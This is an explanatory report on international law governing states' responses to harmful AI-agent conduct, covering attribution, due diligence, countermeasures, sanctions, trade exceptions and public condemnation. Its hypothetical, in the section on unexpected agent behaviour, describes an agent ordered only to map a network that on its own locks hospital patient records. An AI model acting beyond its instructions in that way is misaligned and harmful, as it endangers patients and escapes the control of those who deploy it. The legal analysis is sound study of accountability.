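# How states can respond to AI development that breaches international law: public condemnation, economic incentives and sanctions

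## Which AI conduct breaches international law, and who answers for it

A state that objects to how another country builds or uses artificial intelligence (AI) has three main peaceful ways to press for change. It can condemn the conduct publicly. It can offer an economic incentive, such as access to chips, markets or funds, on condition that the other side complies. It can impose sanctions, which are economic or travel restrictions in response to the conduct. Scholars call the state that applies such a measure the sender. The target is the state, company or person the sender hopes to influence.

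Governments can use public condemnation, economic incentives and sanctions without showing that anyone broke international law. But a breach changes what they can credibly allege and what they may lawfully do. For instance, the victim of a breach may take countermeasures, which are responses that would otherwise be unlawful. Before choosing a tool, a government needs to know whether the AI conduct breached international law and whose breach it was.

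### AI agents and borders

The hardest cases involve AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions, such as running code or using online services, with little human direction. Experts have not settled on one definition, but *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (Rickli and Knappe, 2026) describes a typical design. One component takes in data, and another plans and decides, usually with a large language model like those behind chatbots. A third acts through software tools or machines, and a fourth adjusts later behaviour based on the results. People still set the broad goal, which matters legally because applying the law of state responsibility involves identifying a human act somewhere in the chain of events.

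When an AI agent works online, its developer, its operator, the servers it runs on and the people it harms may be in four different countries. Accidental harm can cross borders as easily as a deliberate attack. For example, an agent that writes faulty code can open a security hole in software that people use worldwide.

In a hypothetical case, a company in State A builds an agent that disrupts hospitals in State B, locking patient records and halting operations. In variant one, State A's military runs the agent. In variant two, a private customer runs it, and State A's government ignores warnings about it. In variant three, criminals run it on a model that anyone can download for free. The patients suffer the same harm in all three variants, but State A's legal position differs greatly.

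### The obligations most at risk

Lawyers mostly start from rules that predate AI. Talita Dias does so in *AI Agents & Global Governance*, a September 2025 policy brief for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group of companies, academics and civil society organisations. The brief examines how general international law, non-binding norms and existing accountability bodies apply to AI agents. The Partnership also summarised the argument and set out the main obligations in *Governing AI Agents Globally*, published on the law and policy website Just Security.

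Sovereignty forbids a state from causing certain kinds of harm on another state's territory or interfering with functions that belong to the other government. The Just Security article gives physical harm as an example and counts healthcare among the protected governmental functions, so the hospital case could breach sovereignty on both counts. The United Kingdom, however, has maintained that sovereignty is a background principle, not a separate rule that a cyber operation can breach. Most other governments that have published a view disagree.

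Non-intervention is narrower. It forbids a state from coercing another over matters the other may decide freely, such as its elections or health policy. The International Court of Justice put coercion at the centre of the rule in 1986, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States. If State A's military shut the hospitals to make State B drop a policy, State A intervened. If the agent shut them by accident while pursuing another goal, State B will struggle to show coercion.

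Very serious effects can also bring AI conduct under the United Nations (UN) Charter's ban on the use of force. Marques (2026) notes in *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* that Australia, Estonia, France and the United States judge cyber operations under this ban mainly by their consequences. The usual markers of a use of force are death, injury, physical destruction and severe disruption of critical infrastructure.

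Due diligence is the duty that matters most when private people run the agent. It requires a state to take reasonable steps to stop anyone from using its territory to harm other states. A state that did what it reasonably could has complied, even if the harm happened anyway. A commission of jurists applied the same idea in 1923, after gunmen on Greek soil murdered members of an international border commission. It advised the League of Nations that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected reasonable measures to prevent the crime and pursue the criminals.

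Some governments treat due diligence in cyberspace as binding law and others as a voluntary norm, and the Just Security article says only that the duty "arguably" covers the development and deployment of agents. It is also unclear whether the duty extends to non-physical harm. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on designing agents to obey treaties, points out that the leading UN text on cross-border harm refers to physical consequences, which many cyber incidents lack. But it also quotes Dias's finding that most states with a public position apply due diligence to online harm as well. State B therefore has a good argument in the ignored-warnings variant, but State A can dispute both the facts and the rule itself.

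Human rights law adds duties toward individuals. The UN covenants on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights require a state to respect people's rights and to protect them against violations by others. Disrupting hospitals threatens the rights to life and health. Lawyers disagree about how far State A owes these duties to patients in another country. State B clearly owes them to its own patients, and may have to protect its hospitals against foreign agents even if State A did nothing wrong.

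### Why building a dangerous system is rarely a breach

These obligations mostly concern what a state does with an agent, or the harm it allows. A company that trains a dangerous agent and keeps it contained has harmed no other state, and neither has its government. The general law of state responsibility is similar. Its main text is the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (reproduced by the Centre for International Law, 2001), which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. Under Article 14, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. State B can warn and protest before its hospitals fail, but under this rule there is not yet a completed breach.

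Military systems are a partial exception. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* argues that a state can incur responsibility before deployment if it fails to ensure during development or acquisition that a system complies with international law. Parties to the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review the legality of new weapons in advance. A few treaties, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, ban the development of a whole class of weapon. The Convention's ban would cover an AI system if it formed part of a biological weapons programme, but not because of its general capability alone.

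No treaty in force forbids a state to build a powerful AI agent, or to let a company build one, merely because the agent is dangerous. The closest thing to a general AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. It requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But it leaves out national defence, lets parties exempt national security activities, and largely excludes research on systems not yet available for use. It takes effect only after five signatories, including three Council members, ratify it, and it binds only the states that join. In 2025 more than 300 experts and 90 organisations called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" for AI, which would address development more directly.

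### When conduct counts as the act of a state

Under Article 2 of the 2001 articles, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an action or failure to act is attributable to it under international law and breaches one of its international obligations. Lawyers call the first element legal attribution, as distinct from public attribution, which is a government's open statement that a named actor carried out an act.

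The International Law Commission (2007) explains in its commentary that private conduct is not, as such, the state's. The company's nationality alone therefore does not make State A responsible for the agent. Four of the articles provide the main routes to attribution:

- **Article 4** covers state organs, such as ministries, courts and armed forces, at every level of government. Variant one belongs here.
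- **Article 5** covers bodies that are not organs but that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers: its policing counts as the state's act and its ticket sales do not. If State A's law gave the AI company powers to carry out official cyber defence, its conduct in that role would count, while its ordinary sales of the agent would not.
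- **Article 8** covers private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control.
- **Article 11** covers conduct that a state acknowledges and adopts as its own after the fact.

Article 8 is hard to satisfy. In the 1986 Nicaragua case, the Court found that the United States had financed and supported the contra rebels. It did not attribute all the rebels' acts to the United States, because that required "effective control" of the particular operations in which the violations took place. A war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser test of "overall control" over an armed group, but it was deciding which rules of war applied to an individual's trial. Under the Commission's commentary, the state must have directed or controlled the specific operation, and it does not become responsible for a corporation's conduct just because it set the corporation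 up. A subsidy to the AI company or a government shareholding in it would therefore not be enough to make the state responsible.

Under Article 11, a state can become responsible for private conduct after the event by adopting it as its own. The best-known example is the 1979 seizure of the United States embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice held that the occupation became an act of Iran once Iran's leaders approved it and decided to maintain it. If State A's government endorsed the criminals' attack on the hospitals and kept it going, variant three could become a case against State A.

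Some lawyers doubt that these rules apply to AI agents. The Partnership's article in Just Security says that agents' actions "are not directly attributable to a state". *Treaty-Following AI* traces the doubt partly to the Commission's commentary, which says that an act of state "must involve some action or omission by a human being or group". The paper replies that this wording requires only some human involvement, which people usually provide when they configure, prompt and launch an agent. It adds that an agent could meet the tests of dependence or control if it runs on a state's computing power, acts on the state's instructions and can be shut down by the state.

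The reply seems convincing for variant one. State A's officers decided to launch the agent, and their decision is the act of a state organ whatever the software's legal status. In 2022, government experts meeting at the UN similarly affirmed that a state remains responsible for wrongful acts involving autonomous weapons.

Proof is a bigger obstacle. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes whose system acted from who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, because answering one question does not settle the others. It also cites the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential expert study of the law on cyber operations. According to the manual, an operation's origin in government infrastructure is "usually insufficient evidence" that the government carried it out. Criminals may have hijacked a ministry's servers, for example. Logs that lead from the hospitals to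 State A's defence ministry would justify suspicion, but State B would still need evidence of who ran the agent.

### When the agent does something nobody expected

Suppose State A's military admits launching the agent but says it ordered the agent only to map a network. The agent locked the hospitals' records without being told to. Under Article 7 of the 2001 articles, a state answers for its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The Commission illustrates the rule with two Mexican officers who failed to extort money from a French national, took him to their barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the men had acted under cover of their status and used means that Mexico had given them.

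Article 7 does not extend to private people whom a state directs under Article 8. The Commission does not attribute their conduct to the state if it was incidental to the operation and escaped the state's control. State A's responsibility for a rogue agent may therefore depend on who ran it. State A probably answers for what the agent did if soldiers ran it, but if a private contractor ran it under military direction, State A can argue that the attack on the hospitals fell outside the operation it controlled.

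Once conduct is attributed to State A, State B must still show that it breached an obligation. The International Law Commission says there is no general requirement of intent or fault, so whether State A's state of mind matters depends on the obligation. A sovereignty claim can rest largely on the effects of the conduct. Intervention requires coercion, which is hard to show when the harm was accidental. Due diligence depends on what State A knew or should have known, and on what it could reasonably have done. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable error excuses a state that mistakenly uses force in self-defence. After an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that such a mistake might not make it legally responsible, and several governments seemed to agree.

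Marques argues that because AI is opaque, the law should move toward objective tests of effects, causation and reasonable foreseeability. On this view, a state that deploys an agent without adequate testing, safeguards or supervision is responsible for the harm caused by the agent's predictable behaviour. Anyone who releases targeted malicious software, for example, can foresee that it may spread. Marques points to Stuxnet, which its makers reportedly aimed at particular industrial control systems and which spread well beyond them.

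The argument works well for known types of failure, but it leaves open how specific the foresight must be, and states have not settled the point. State A could probably foresee that a powerful agent might exceed its instructions in some way, but it may have had no reason to expect an attack on hospitals. Requiring only general foresight would make a state answerable for nearly everything its agents do. But if the state must have foreseen the particular harm, operators of the least predictable agents would have the best defence, which seems perverse.

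A defence of force majeure, meaning an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes compliance materially impossible, would probably not help State A much. Article 23 rules out the defence where the state contributed to the situation or assumed the risk of it. A military that releases an agent it knows to be unpredictable has arguably done both.

### Companies and criminals

Armed groups have duties under the laws of war, and State B can prosecute criminals under its own law if it can arrest them. International law does not generally bind companies directly. The main international standard for them is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, a company should assess how its activities affect human rights, act on the findings, track the results and report on them. This process is also called due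 diligence, but it is distinct from a state's duty to protect other states. An article in Just Security applies it to the design, development and deployment of AI agents. A company that ignores it breaks no binding rule of international law, although national law may impose similar duties.

States can also meet their own duty by regulating companies. Luo (2026) looks at firms that rent out computing power. These firms can identify customers, keep records, monitor some uses and cut off access. Luo asks how a state could meet its own duty through them, without claiming that the firms themselves owe a general duty under international law. In variant two, State A could have told the agent's cloud provider to suspend the account after the first credible warning, and State A's failure to do so would strengthen State B's claim. Regulating providers helps less in variant three, because criminals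 who run a downloaded model on their own machines have no provider who could stop them.

The likely results for State A are as follows.

| Variant | Is the agent's conduct State A's act? | State B's best legal claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: State A's military ran the agent | Yes, under Article 4 | Breach of sovereignty, or a more serious breach if the facts support it | Proving who ran it, and coercion if State B alleges intervention |
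| Two: State A ignored warnings | No, but the failure to act is State A's own | Breach of due diligence | Showing that the duty is binding, and that State A could have acted |
| Three: criminals ran a downloadable model | No, unless State A directed or adopted it | Often none against State A | Finding the criminals, or a failure by State A |

### Three grounds of complaint

State B may have good reason to object even when it has no legal claim. It can object because the conduct breaches international law, departs from a non-binding norm, or conflicts with State B's own law or interests.

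Non-binding texts include the UN's voluntary norms on state behaviour in cyberspace, the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (a group of mostly wealthy countries), and the Guiding Principles as they apply to companies. These texts are often more specific than the law, and a government can cite them without proving legal attribution. Governments also draw the line between law and norm in different places. One that regards cyber due diligence as law will call State A's inaction in variant two a breach, while one that regards it as voluntary will call the inaction irresponsible.

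A sender that denies advanced chips to a rival because it fears the rival's military is acting on its own law or interests. It may have sound reasons, even if the rival has broken no international obligation. Many measures that people call AI sanctions may rest only on the sender's own law or interests. Senders have a motive to present these measures as responses to breaches of international law, since an accusation of illegality attracts more support from other countries than an appeal to national advantage.

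The Partnership on AI focuses on breaches and norms. It writes in Just Security that a state in breach must stop and remedy the harm. It lists three ways to put pressure on a state that refuses: a case before an international court, a decision of the UN Security Council, and countermeasures by the victim, for which it gives sanctions as an example. It adds that no central enforcement body exists and that political divisions often paralyse the Council. It does not list economic incentives. In its summary of the brief, it presents public criticism, or "calling out unlawful state behavior", as something companies gain from doing. Many sanctions are not countermeasures, because they break no obligation and so need no prior breach to justify them.

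### When compliance pays

A simple model shows how condemnation, incentives and sanctions might together change a target's decision. Let G be the target's gain from violating a rule, I the value of the incentive, S the cost of the sanction, R the loss of reputation, and p the chance that the sender detects a violation. A target that complies receives I. A target that violates always gains G. If the sender does not detect the violation, the target keeps the incentive too. If the sender does detect it, the target loses the incentive and suffers S and R. The expected value of violating is therefore

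G + (1 − p)I − p(S + R).

Compliance pays when I is at least as large as this sum, which simplifies to

p(I + S + R) ≥ G.

With G = 100, I = 60, S = 50 and R = 10, the target loses 120 if the sender detects a violation. The target does better by complying only if the probability of detection, p, is at least 100/120, or about 0.83. Without the incentive, the target would lose only 60, so even certain detection would not deter a violation that gains it 100.

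That threshold is hard to meet for AI, because detection takes several steps. If State B has a 90% chance of recognising that an agent caused the hospital failures, and then a 90% chance of tracing the agent to State A, p is only 0.81, and State A would do slightly better by violating.

A sender can lower the threshold by paying the incentive only on proof of compliance. A violator then loses I whether or not the sender detects the violation, so the condition becomes I + p(S + R) ≥ G. With the same numbers, p only needs to be about 0.67. This approach depends on verification, the methods one party uses to check whether another keeps a rule.

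False accusations raise the threshold. If a sender wrongly punishes compliant targets with probability q, the original condition becomes (p − q)(I + S + R) ≥ G. At q = 0.1, p must reach about 0.93, because a target that expects punishment anyway has less reason to comply. Weak evidence of who ran an agent therefore reduces deterrence both by letting some violators escape and by exposing innocent targets to punishment.

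The model assumes that the target makes a choice, an assumption that fits some of the hospital variants better than others. In variant one, State A's military may have chosen the attack, and G is what it hoped to gain. If the attack was an accident, the relevant choice came earlier, and G is the time and money the military saved by testing the agent less. In variant two, G is what State A saved by leaving a domestic company alone. In variant three, the criminals made the choice, and measures against State A can influence them only if State A can stop them.

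## Which responses international law allows

A state may respond with retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks none of its international obligations, whether or not the target has done anything wrong. Any other measure would be unlawful if the target had done nothing wrong, so the responding state needs an excuse for it. The usual excuse is that the measure is a countermeasure, a response to another state's earlier breach that meets a set of conditions.

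State B can use retorsion at any time, even in response to an AI agent that has not yet harmed anyone, but it can take countermeasures only after a breach of international law.

Moiseienko (2023), in *Legal*, an article on frozen Russian assets, points out that the term "sanction" has no meaning of its own in international law. To judge whether a measure is lawful, lawyers have to ask which treaties and customary rules (unwritten rules that states follow as law) it affects.

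### Sorting the main measures

| Measure | Unlawful without a prior breach? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public condemnation | No | Very little |
| Ending aid | No, if the aid was voluntary | A treaty that promises the aid |
| Refusing to sell AI chips | No, under general international law | A trade agreement |
| Freezing a company's assets | Often not | Human rights law or an investment treaty |
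| Freezing a central bank's assets | Lawyers disagree | Whether state immunity covers government orders |
| Suspending a treaty | Usually yes | A serious breach of the same treaty by the target |

*Countermeasures*, which combines the International Law Commission's commentary on its 2001 articles with later rulings, lists the withdrawal of voluntary aid as retorsion. Suspending aid owed under a treaty, however, requires a legal justification. The Netherlands suspended a treaty that entitled Suriname to subsidies after Suriname's military government cracked down on its opponents in December 1982. The Dutch government argued that the human rights violations were a fundamental change of circumstances, which can justify suspending a treaty, and did not claim to be taking a countermeasure.

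The law of treaties also lets a state suspend a treaty after a "material", or serious, breach by the other side. A valid suspension temporarily lifts the state's obligation, so the state needs no legal excuse for not performing it. A state that takes a countermeasure temporarily fails to perform a treaty that is still in force. States can also take countermeasures in response to minor breaches.

A central bank's money is the hardest item to classify. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze Russian reserves that Moiseienko puts at about $350 billion. State immunity protects a state and its property from other states' courts, but scholars disagree about whether it also protects them from freezes ordered by governments, as these were. Moiseienko calls the question finely balanced and leans toward the view that immunity does not apply. Van der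 Horst (2023), in *Illegal, Unless*, argues that it does, because immunity follows from the equality of sovereign states, and a foreign government has no more authority over an equal's property than a foreign court has.

Both authors nonetheless think the freeze can be justified as a countermeasure, although Moiseienko is much more confident. A court may now have to consider the matter. In December 2025 the European Union (EU) decided to keep about €210 billion of the reserves frozen indefinitely. Russia's central bank challenged the decision in an EU court, citing sovereign immunity among other grounds, as The Moscow Times reported in *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU's Indefinite Asset Freeze in European Court* (2026).

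### The conditions for countermeasures

Articles 49 to 54 of the 2001 articles cover countermeasures. Two earlier disputes, one over flights and one over a river, shaped the conditions for using them and show how tribunals apply those conditions.

In May 1978 France refused to let Pan American passengers disembark in Paris because the airline had moved them to a smaller plane in London, which France believed a 1946 agreement forbade. The United States responded by ordering a ban on French airlines' flights from Paris to the American west coast via Montreal, although the ban was contrary to the same agreement. The arbitral tribunal in the *Air Services Agreement Case* (1978) held that Pan American was entitled to change planes and that the United States was entitled to respond as it did.

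Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube. Hungary suspended its main works in 1989 after intense domestic criticism, and later abandoned them. In 1992, Czechoslovakia dammed the river on its own territory and took 80 to 90 percent of the water for its own use. In the *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice found that Hungary had acted unlawfully, but rejected the argument that Czechoslovakia's diversion was a lawful countermeasure.

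A state may take countermeasures only against a state that has actually breached international law. Sincerely believing that a breach occurred is not enough, and the International Law Commission warns that a state relying on its own assessment does so at its own risk. If State B stops performing a treaty with State A over harm caused through State A's servers, and then learns that criminals had hijacked those servers, State B has broken the treaty and cannot excuse this as a countermeasure.

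A countermeasure must target the state responsible for the breach. It may have side effects on others, such as a company that loses business when State B suspends a trade agreement, but it does not excuse violating rights that belong to them. Mexico imposed a tax that hurt American corn syrup producers and defended it as a response to American breaches of the North American Free Trade Agreement. In 2008 an arbitral tribunal held that the agreement gave foreign investors rights of their own, which Mexico could not override because of a dispute with their government. A foreign AI company with similar treaty rights could make the same argument.

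A state may take countermeasures only to make the target stop the breach and repair the harm, not to punish it. State B may therefore keep a countermeasure in place after the agent has shut down if State A still refuses to compensate the hospitals. Once State A has met all its obligations, State B must end the measure under Article 53.

Under Article 52, the injured state must first call on the other state to comply, then give notice of its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. It may skip the notice and the offer for urgent steps that preserve its rights, such as temporarily freezing money that the other state could move within hours. Czechoslovakia met the first requirement because it had repeatedly asked Hungary to resume work.

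Negotiations do not rule out countermeasures. The arbitral tribunal in the flights case thought it unrealistic to ban them during talks, but it urged "a spirit of great moderation" because retaliation can escalate. It also noted that the United States had proposed arbitration the day after the incident in Paris. Under Article 52, a sender must suspend its countermeasures once the breach has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can make decisions binding on both sides. The sender may resume them if the target does not take part in the proceedings in good faith.

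A countermeasure must also be proportionate to the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake. The tribunals considered more than financial losses. The American ban would have cost the French airlines more than France's action cost Pan American, but the arbitrators gave weight to the principle at issue, which affected American air transport agreements with many countries. They found the response not "clearly disproportionate", though one arbitrator had serious doubts. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice emphasised Hungary's right to a fair share of a common river, which Hungary had not lost by breaching the treaty.

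The two rulings leave State B some freedom in how it responds, but little certainty. It does not have to answer an AI attack with another AI attack, and it may suspend an unrelated obligation instead. However, *Countermeasures* advises that a response is more likely to be proportionate if it involves the same or a closely related obligation. After an attack on a hospital, suspending a treaty on technical cooperation would be easier to defend than closing a shared river to navigation.

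Under Article 49, the sender should as far as possible choose a measure that lets it later resume the obligation it has suspended. A freeze fits this condition well because the sender can release the money. Confiscation is much harder to reconcile with it. *From Deep Freeze to Seize* (Buatte, 2026) makes the legal case for confiscation, but the EU has so far not seized the Russian reserves. The same distinction applies to computer systems. Temporarily blocking State A's access to a rented data centre is reversible, while erasing the only copy of a model is probably not.

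Whatever the target has done, Article 50 prohibits countermeasures that threaten or use force, violate fundamental human rights or breach the humanitarian rules against reprisals. It also protects peremptory norms, which are rules that no state may set aside, and the inviolability of diplomats and embassies. State B therefore could not disable State A's hospitals in return, and it should be careful about cutting off computing services that State A's clinics need to treat patients.

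### Can other states join in?

Suppose State B is small and has little leverage, so it asks State C for help. State C can always use retorsion, but whether it may also take countermeasures is one of the most disputed questions in this area of law.

Article 48 lets states that were not individually injured demand that a breach stop, if the obligation protects a shared interest or is owed to the whole international community. The ban on aggression is the standard example. But Article 54 provides only that these states may take "lawful measures". The Commission chose that phrase because it could not agree that such measures include countermeasures. In 2001 it found that state practice was limited and that uninjured states had no clearly recognised right to take countermeasures.

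Governments had acted as if they had some such right. In 1981, after Poland imposed martial law, the United States and other Western countries suspended Polish and Soviet airlines' landing rights without following the procedures in their aviation treaties. In 1986 the United States withdrew South African Airways' landing rights over apartheid. European states banned Yugoslav flights in 1998 during the Kosovo crisis. Britain at first planned to give Yugoslavia the year's notice its treaty required, but then imposed the ban immediately, citing "moral and political grounds".

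Such explanations make the practice weak evidence of law. A customary rule exists only if states behave in a certain way and believe that the law allows or requires it. States that impose sanctions rarely say they are taking countermeasures. Moiseienko finds this understandable, because a government that said so would be admitting that its conduct is lawful only because of someone else's breach.

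Governments have discussed countermeasures more explicitly in the debate over cyber operations. Delerue's *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace* distinguishes two claims that governments often mix up. Supporters of third-party countermeasures justify them by the importance of the breached obligation, which must be owed to a group of states or to all states. The argument for collective countermeasures rests instead on a request from the victim state, whatever obligation was breached.

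By June 2025, 33 states had published positions on international law in cyberspace, and Delerue found that 11 discussed countermeasures by uninjured states. Six clearly supported them in some form: Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Ireland and Poland. France and Canada said current law does not permit collective countermeasures. New Zealand was open to them in limited circumstances. Neither the United States nor China was among the 11.

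Supporters argue that the present rule is unfair to victims who lack the skills or resources to respond, and that a state may already ask allies to help defend it against an armed attack. Opponents fear that powerful states will appoint themselves enforcers. They can cite the 1986 Nicaragua case, in which the International Court of Justice held that Nicaragua's alleged acts could have justified countermeasures only by its victims, not by the United States. Delerue suggests that the Court might have decided differently if the victims had asked for help and the United States had not used force.

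If State A's attack on the hospital was grave enough to count as aggression, State C can invoke an obligation owed to everyone. If the attack only breached State B's sovereignty, State C probably has to rely on State B's request, and only Costa Rica, Estonia and Ireland appear to accept that basis clearly. A safer option for State C is to assist State B's own countermeasures, for example by lending it the analysts it needs to trace the agent. Chatham House's *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (2024) rejects countermeasures by states that were not injured, but accepts that those states may assist the victim's countermeasures if the assistance is otherwise lawful.

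### The Security Council and the veto

The UN Security Council can avoid this dispute. Article 41 of the UN Charter allows it to order every member to take measures short of armed force, including cutting economic relations, communications and diplomatic ties. Members must comply, and Article 103 gives their Charter duties priority over their duties under other treaties.

The UN Security Council can act once it finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. This is mainly a political judgement and does not require a breach of international law. The Council could in theory act against an AI programme before any harm occurred. It can also act against private groups. In 1999 it imposed sanctions on the Taliban, and it later extended them to al-Qaeda's members and supporters wherever they were.

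A UN Security Council decision needs votes from nine of the 15 members and no veto from the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). A permanent member may veto measures against itself. In March 2024 Russia's veto ended the work of the UN expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, although the sanctions remained in force. The Council is therefore very unlikely to impose measures on the United States or China, the two leading AI powers, or on a close ally that either wants to protect. Measures against a criminal network that worries all five permanent members are more plausible.

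### Trade rules and the security exception

Without a Council decision, a refusal to sell chips may conflict with World Trade Organization (WTO) law. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade forbids most export bans and restrictive export licences, and requires members to treat one another's trade equally. In December 2022 China brought a WTO complaint against American controls on advanced chips.

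A WTO member that believes another has broken trade rules must win its case and obtain authorisation from the organisation's Dispute Settlement Body before it can retaliate. It is less clear whether a member may break WTO rules as a countermeasure against a different kind of breach, such as an attack on hospitals. The European Communities called this a difficult question in a 2005 WTO case over Mexico's tax on soft drinks. The panel rejected Mexico's defence on narrower grounds.

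Senders therefore tend to rely on the security exception in Article XXI. It lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including war "or other emergency in international relations". A separate clause covers goods meant to supply a military establishment, which could include chips for State A's armed forces. The WTO's agreement on services has a similar exception that could apply to cloud computing.

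For decades governments disagreed about whether a panel could review a claim under this exception. In 1982, European Community members and others relied on the exception to ban Argentine imports after Argentina took control of part of the Falkland Islands, and several trading partners disputed this use of it. No panel interpreted the exception in a final ruling until *Russia – Traffic in Transit* in 2019. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods from crossing Russian territory to reach Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that only Russia could judge its own security.

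The panel disagreed with Russia about the panel's powers but ruled in Russia's favour. It held that a panel must decide objectively whether an emergency exists, and described one as armed conflict, latent conflict, heightened tension or general instability around a state. Each member then mostly decides for itself what its essential security interests are and what they require. But it must act in good faith, and its measure must have at least a plausible connection to those interests. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more clearly the member has to explain the interest. Relations between Russia and Ukraine since 2014 easily qualified as an emergency.

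State B could make a good case after a military attack on its hospitals. A state that restricts chip sales because a rival might build dangerous AI in ten years would find it harder to show that an emergency already exists, although the military supply clause might still help. In December 2022, WTO panels rejected the United States' use of the exception for its steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. A state that loses can therefore block the ruling by appealing, unless it has agreed to another form of appeal.

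### Are unilateral sanctions unlawful coercion?

Many governments, especially in developing countries, object to economic sanctions that the Security Council has not authorised. The UN General Assembly said in its 1970 declaration on friendly relations that no state may use economic measures to coerce another into giving up the exercise of its sovereign rights. Since the 1990s the Assembly has regularly passed resolutions against "unilateral coercive measures", usually over the opposition of the United States and European countries.

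The resolutions reflect a concern that many Commission members from developing countries raised during the drafting of the 2001 articles. They warned that strong states would use countermeasures against weak ones, which could not realistically respond in kind. Only a few economies can do serious damage by denying others access to their banks or advanced chips. Broad sanctions can also harm people who had no part in their government's decisions.

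The usual view is that a state may choose its trading partners unless it has promised otherwise. The International Court of Justice supported this view in the Nicaragua case. The United States had ended aid to Nicaragua, cut its sugar quota by 90 percent and then banned trade. The Court did not regard these measures as a breach of the rule against intervention, but it found that the trade ban violated a 1956 friendship treaty between the two countries. General Assembly resolutions do not themselves bind states, and many of those on coercive measures condemn measures "not in accordance with international law", a phrase that does not settle which measures are unlawful.

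The objection that sanctions violate the principle of non-intervention is weakest when the target has broken a rule, for example by disabling foreign hospitals, because the principle doesn't protect that choice. Sanctions meant to stop a state from building powerful AI are harder to defend, because no general rule forbids building it. Moiseienko cites a recent argument by the legal scholar Marko Milanovic that otherwise lawful sanctions can amount to coercion if they cause severe harm, and would be unlawful if they also intrude on matters that international law leaves to the target state. This is still a minority reading, but a total cut-off from computing power would be a natural test case for it.

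### The three hospital cases

In variant one, State A's military ran the agent. State B can immediately condemn the attack, expel diplomats and end voluntary aid. If it has solid evidence, it can also demand that State A stop and pay compensation, and it can then take countermeasures. Freezing State A's public funds would be a sensible choice because it is reversible and, in urgent cases, needs no advance notice. State B may still be able to take countermeasures if the attack was an accident, since a state can breach some obligations without intent.

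State B might prefer to hack the servers that run the agent. The law of countermeasures could permit this if the operation was proportionate and did not amount to a use of force, though Delerue found no state that had publicly justified a cyber operation this way. GCSP's *Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, a joint study by European and Chinese scholars, records agreement that customary law permits countermeasures but disagreement about the conditions for using them online. State A might therefore treat the operation as an attack even if State B regards it as enforcement.

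In variant two, State A ignored warnings about a private customer's agent. Any countermeasure must respond to State A's own failure to act and aim to end it. If due diligence is only a voluntary norm, State B is probably limited to retorsion. A government that has publicly called due diligence voluntary will struggle to argue that it is binding when its own hospitals fail. State B can also ban the company that built the agent from its market, subject to any trade or investment treaty.

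In variant three, criminals ran a downloaded model, and State A neither helped them nor neglected a duty to stop them. State B cannot take countermeasures, because these suspend an obligation owed to a state in breach, and no state is in breach here. If State B breaks into the criminals' computers on State A's territory, it may violate State A's sovereignty. It could plead necessity, a narrow defence for acts that are the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger.

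State B can still take any measure that was already lawful. It can prosecute the criminals, refuse them entry, freeze their money in its banks and forbid its companies to deal with them, as long as it respects their human rights. Its allies can do the same without claiming any right to take countermeasures. CCDCOE's *Scenario 17*, a legal exercise from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, similarly separates these measures from countermeasures. The victim asks its allies for travel bans and asset freezes against the individual hackers, and for countermeasures against the state behind them. In variant three, only the request concerning the individuals would make sense.

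## Public condemnation of states and companies

Public condemnation is an open statement that the conduct of a named state, company or criminal group is wrong. It is the easiest of the three tools to use lawfully, and it is also quick. State B could condemn the attack on its hospitals within a day, long before it had the evidence needed for countermeasures.

Condemnation usually depends on public attribution. If State B cannot say who ran the agent, it can still deplore what happened, but this puts nobody in particular under pressure. A government can also attribute an act without condemning it, by saying only who did it.

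### The parts of an accusation

A complete accusation identifies the act and the actor, discloses evidence, invokes a legal rule and makes a demand. For example, State B might accuse State A's military of running an AI agent that locked patient records at twelve hospitals. State B would publish server logs showing that the military ran the agent, state that the attack violated its sovereignty, and demand that State A shut down the agent and pay for the damage.

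Most real accusations omit at least one of three things: evidence, the rule allegedly broken, or a demand. Without evidence, other governments have to take State B's word. If State B does not name a rule, they cannot tell whether it is alleging a breach of international law or only voicing displeasure. If it makes no demand, State A is unsure what would end the dispute.

Governments are especially likely to omit the legal rule when they publicly condemn a breach. Finnemore and Hollis (2020) observed in *Beyond Naming and Shaming* that states complaining about cyber operations were not invoking international law. One plausible reason is that by calling an operation illegal, a government accepts the same limit on its own hackers.

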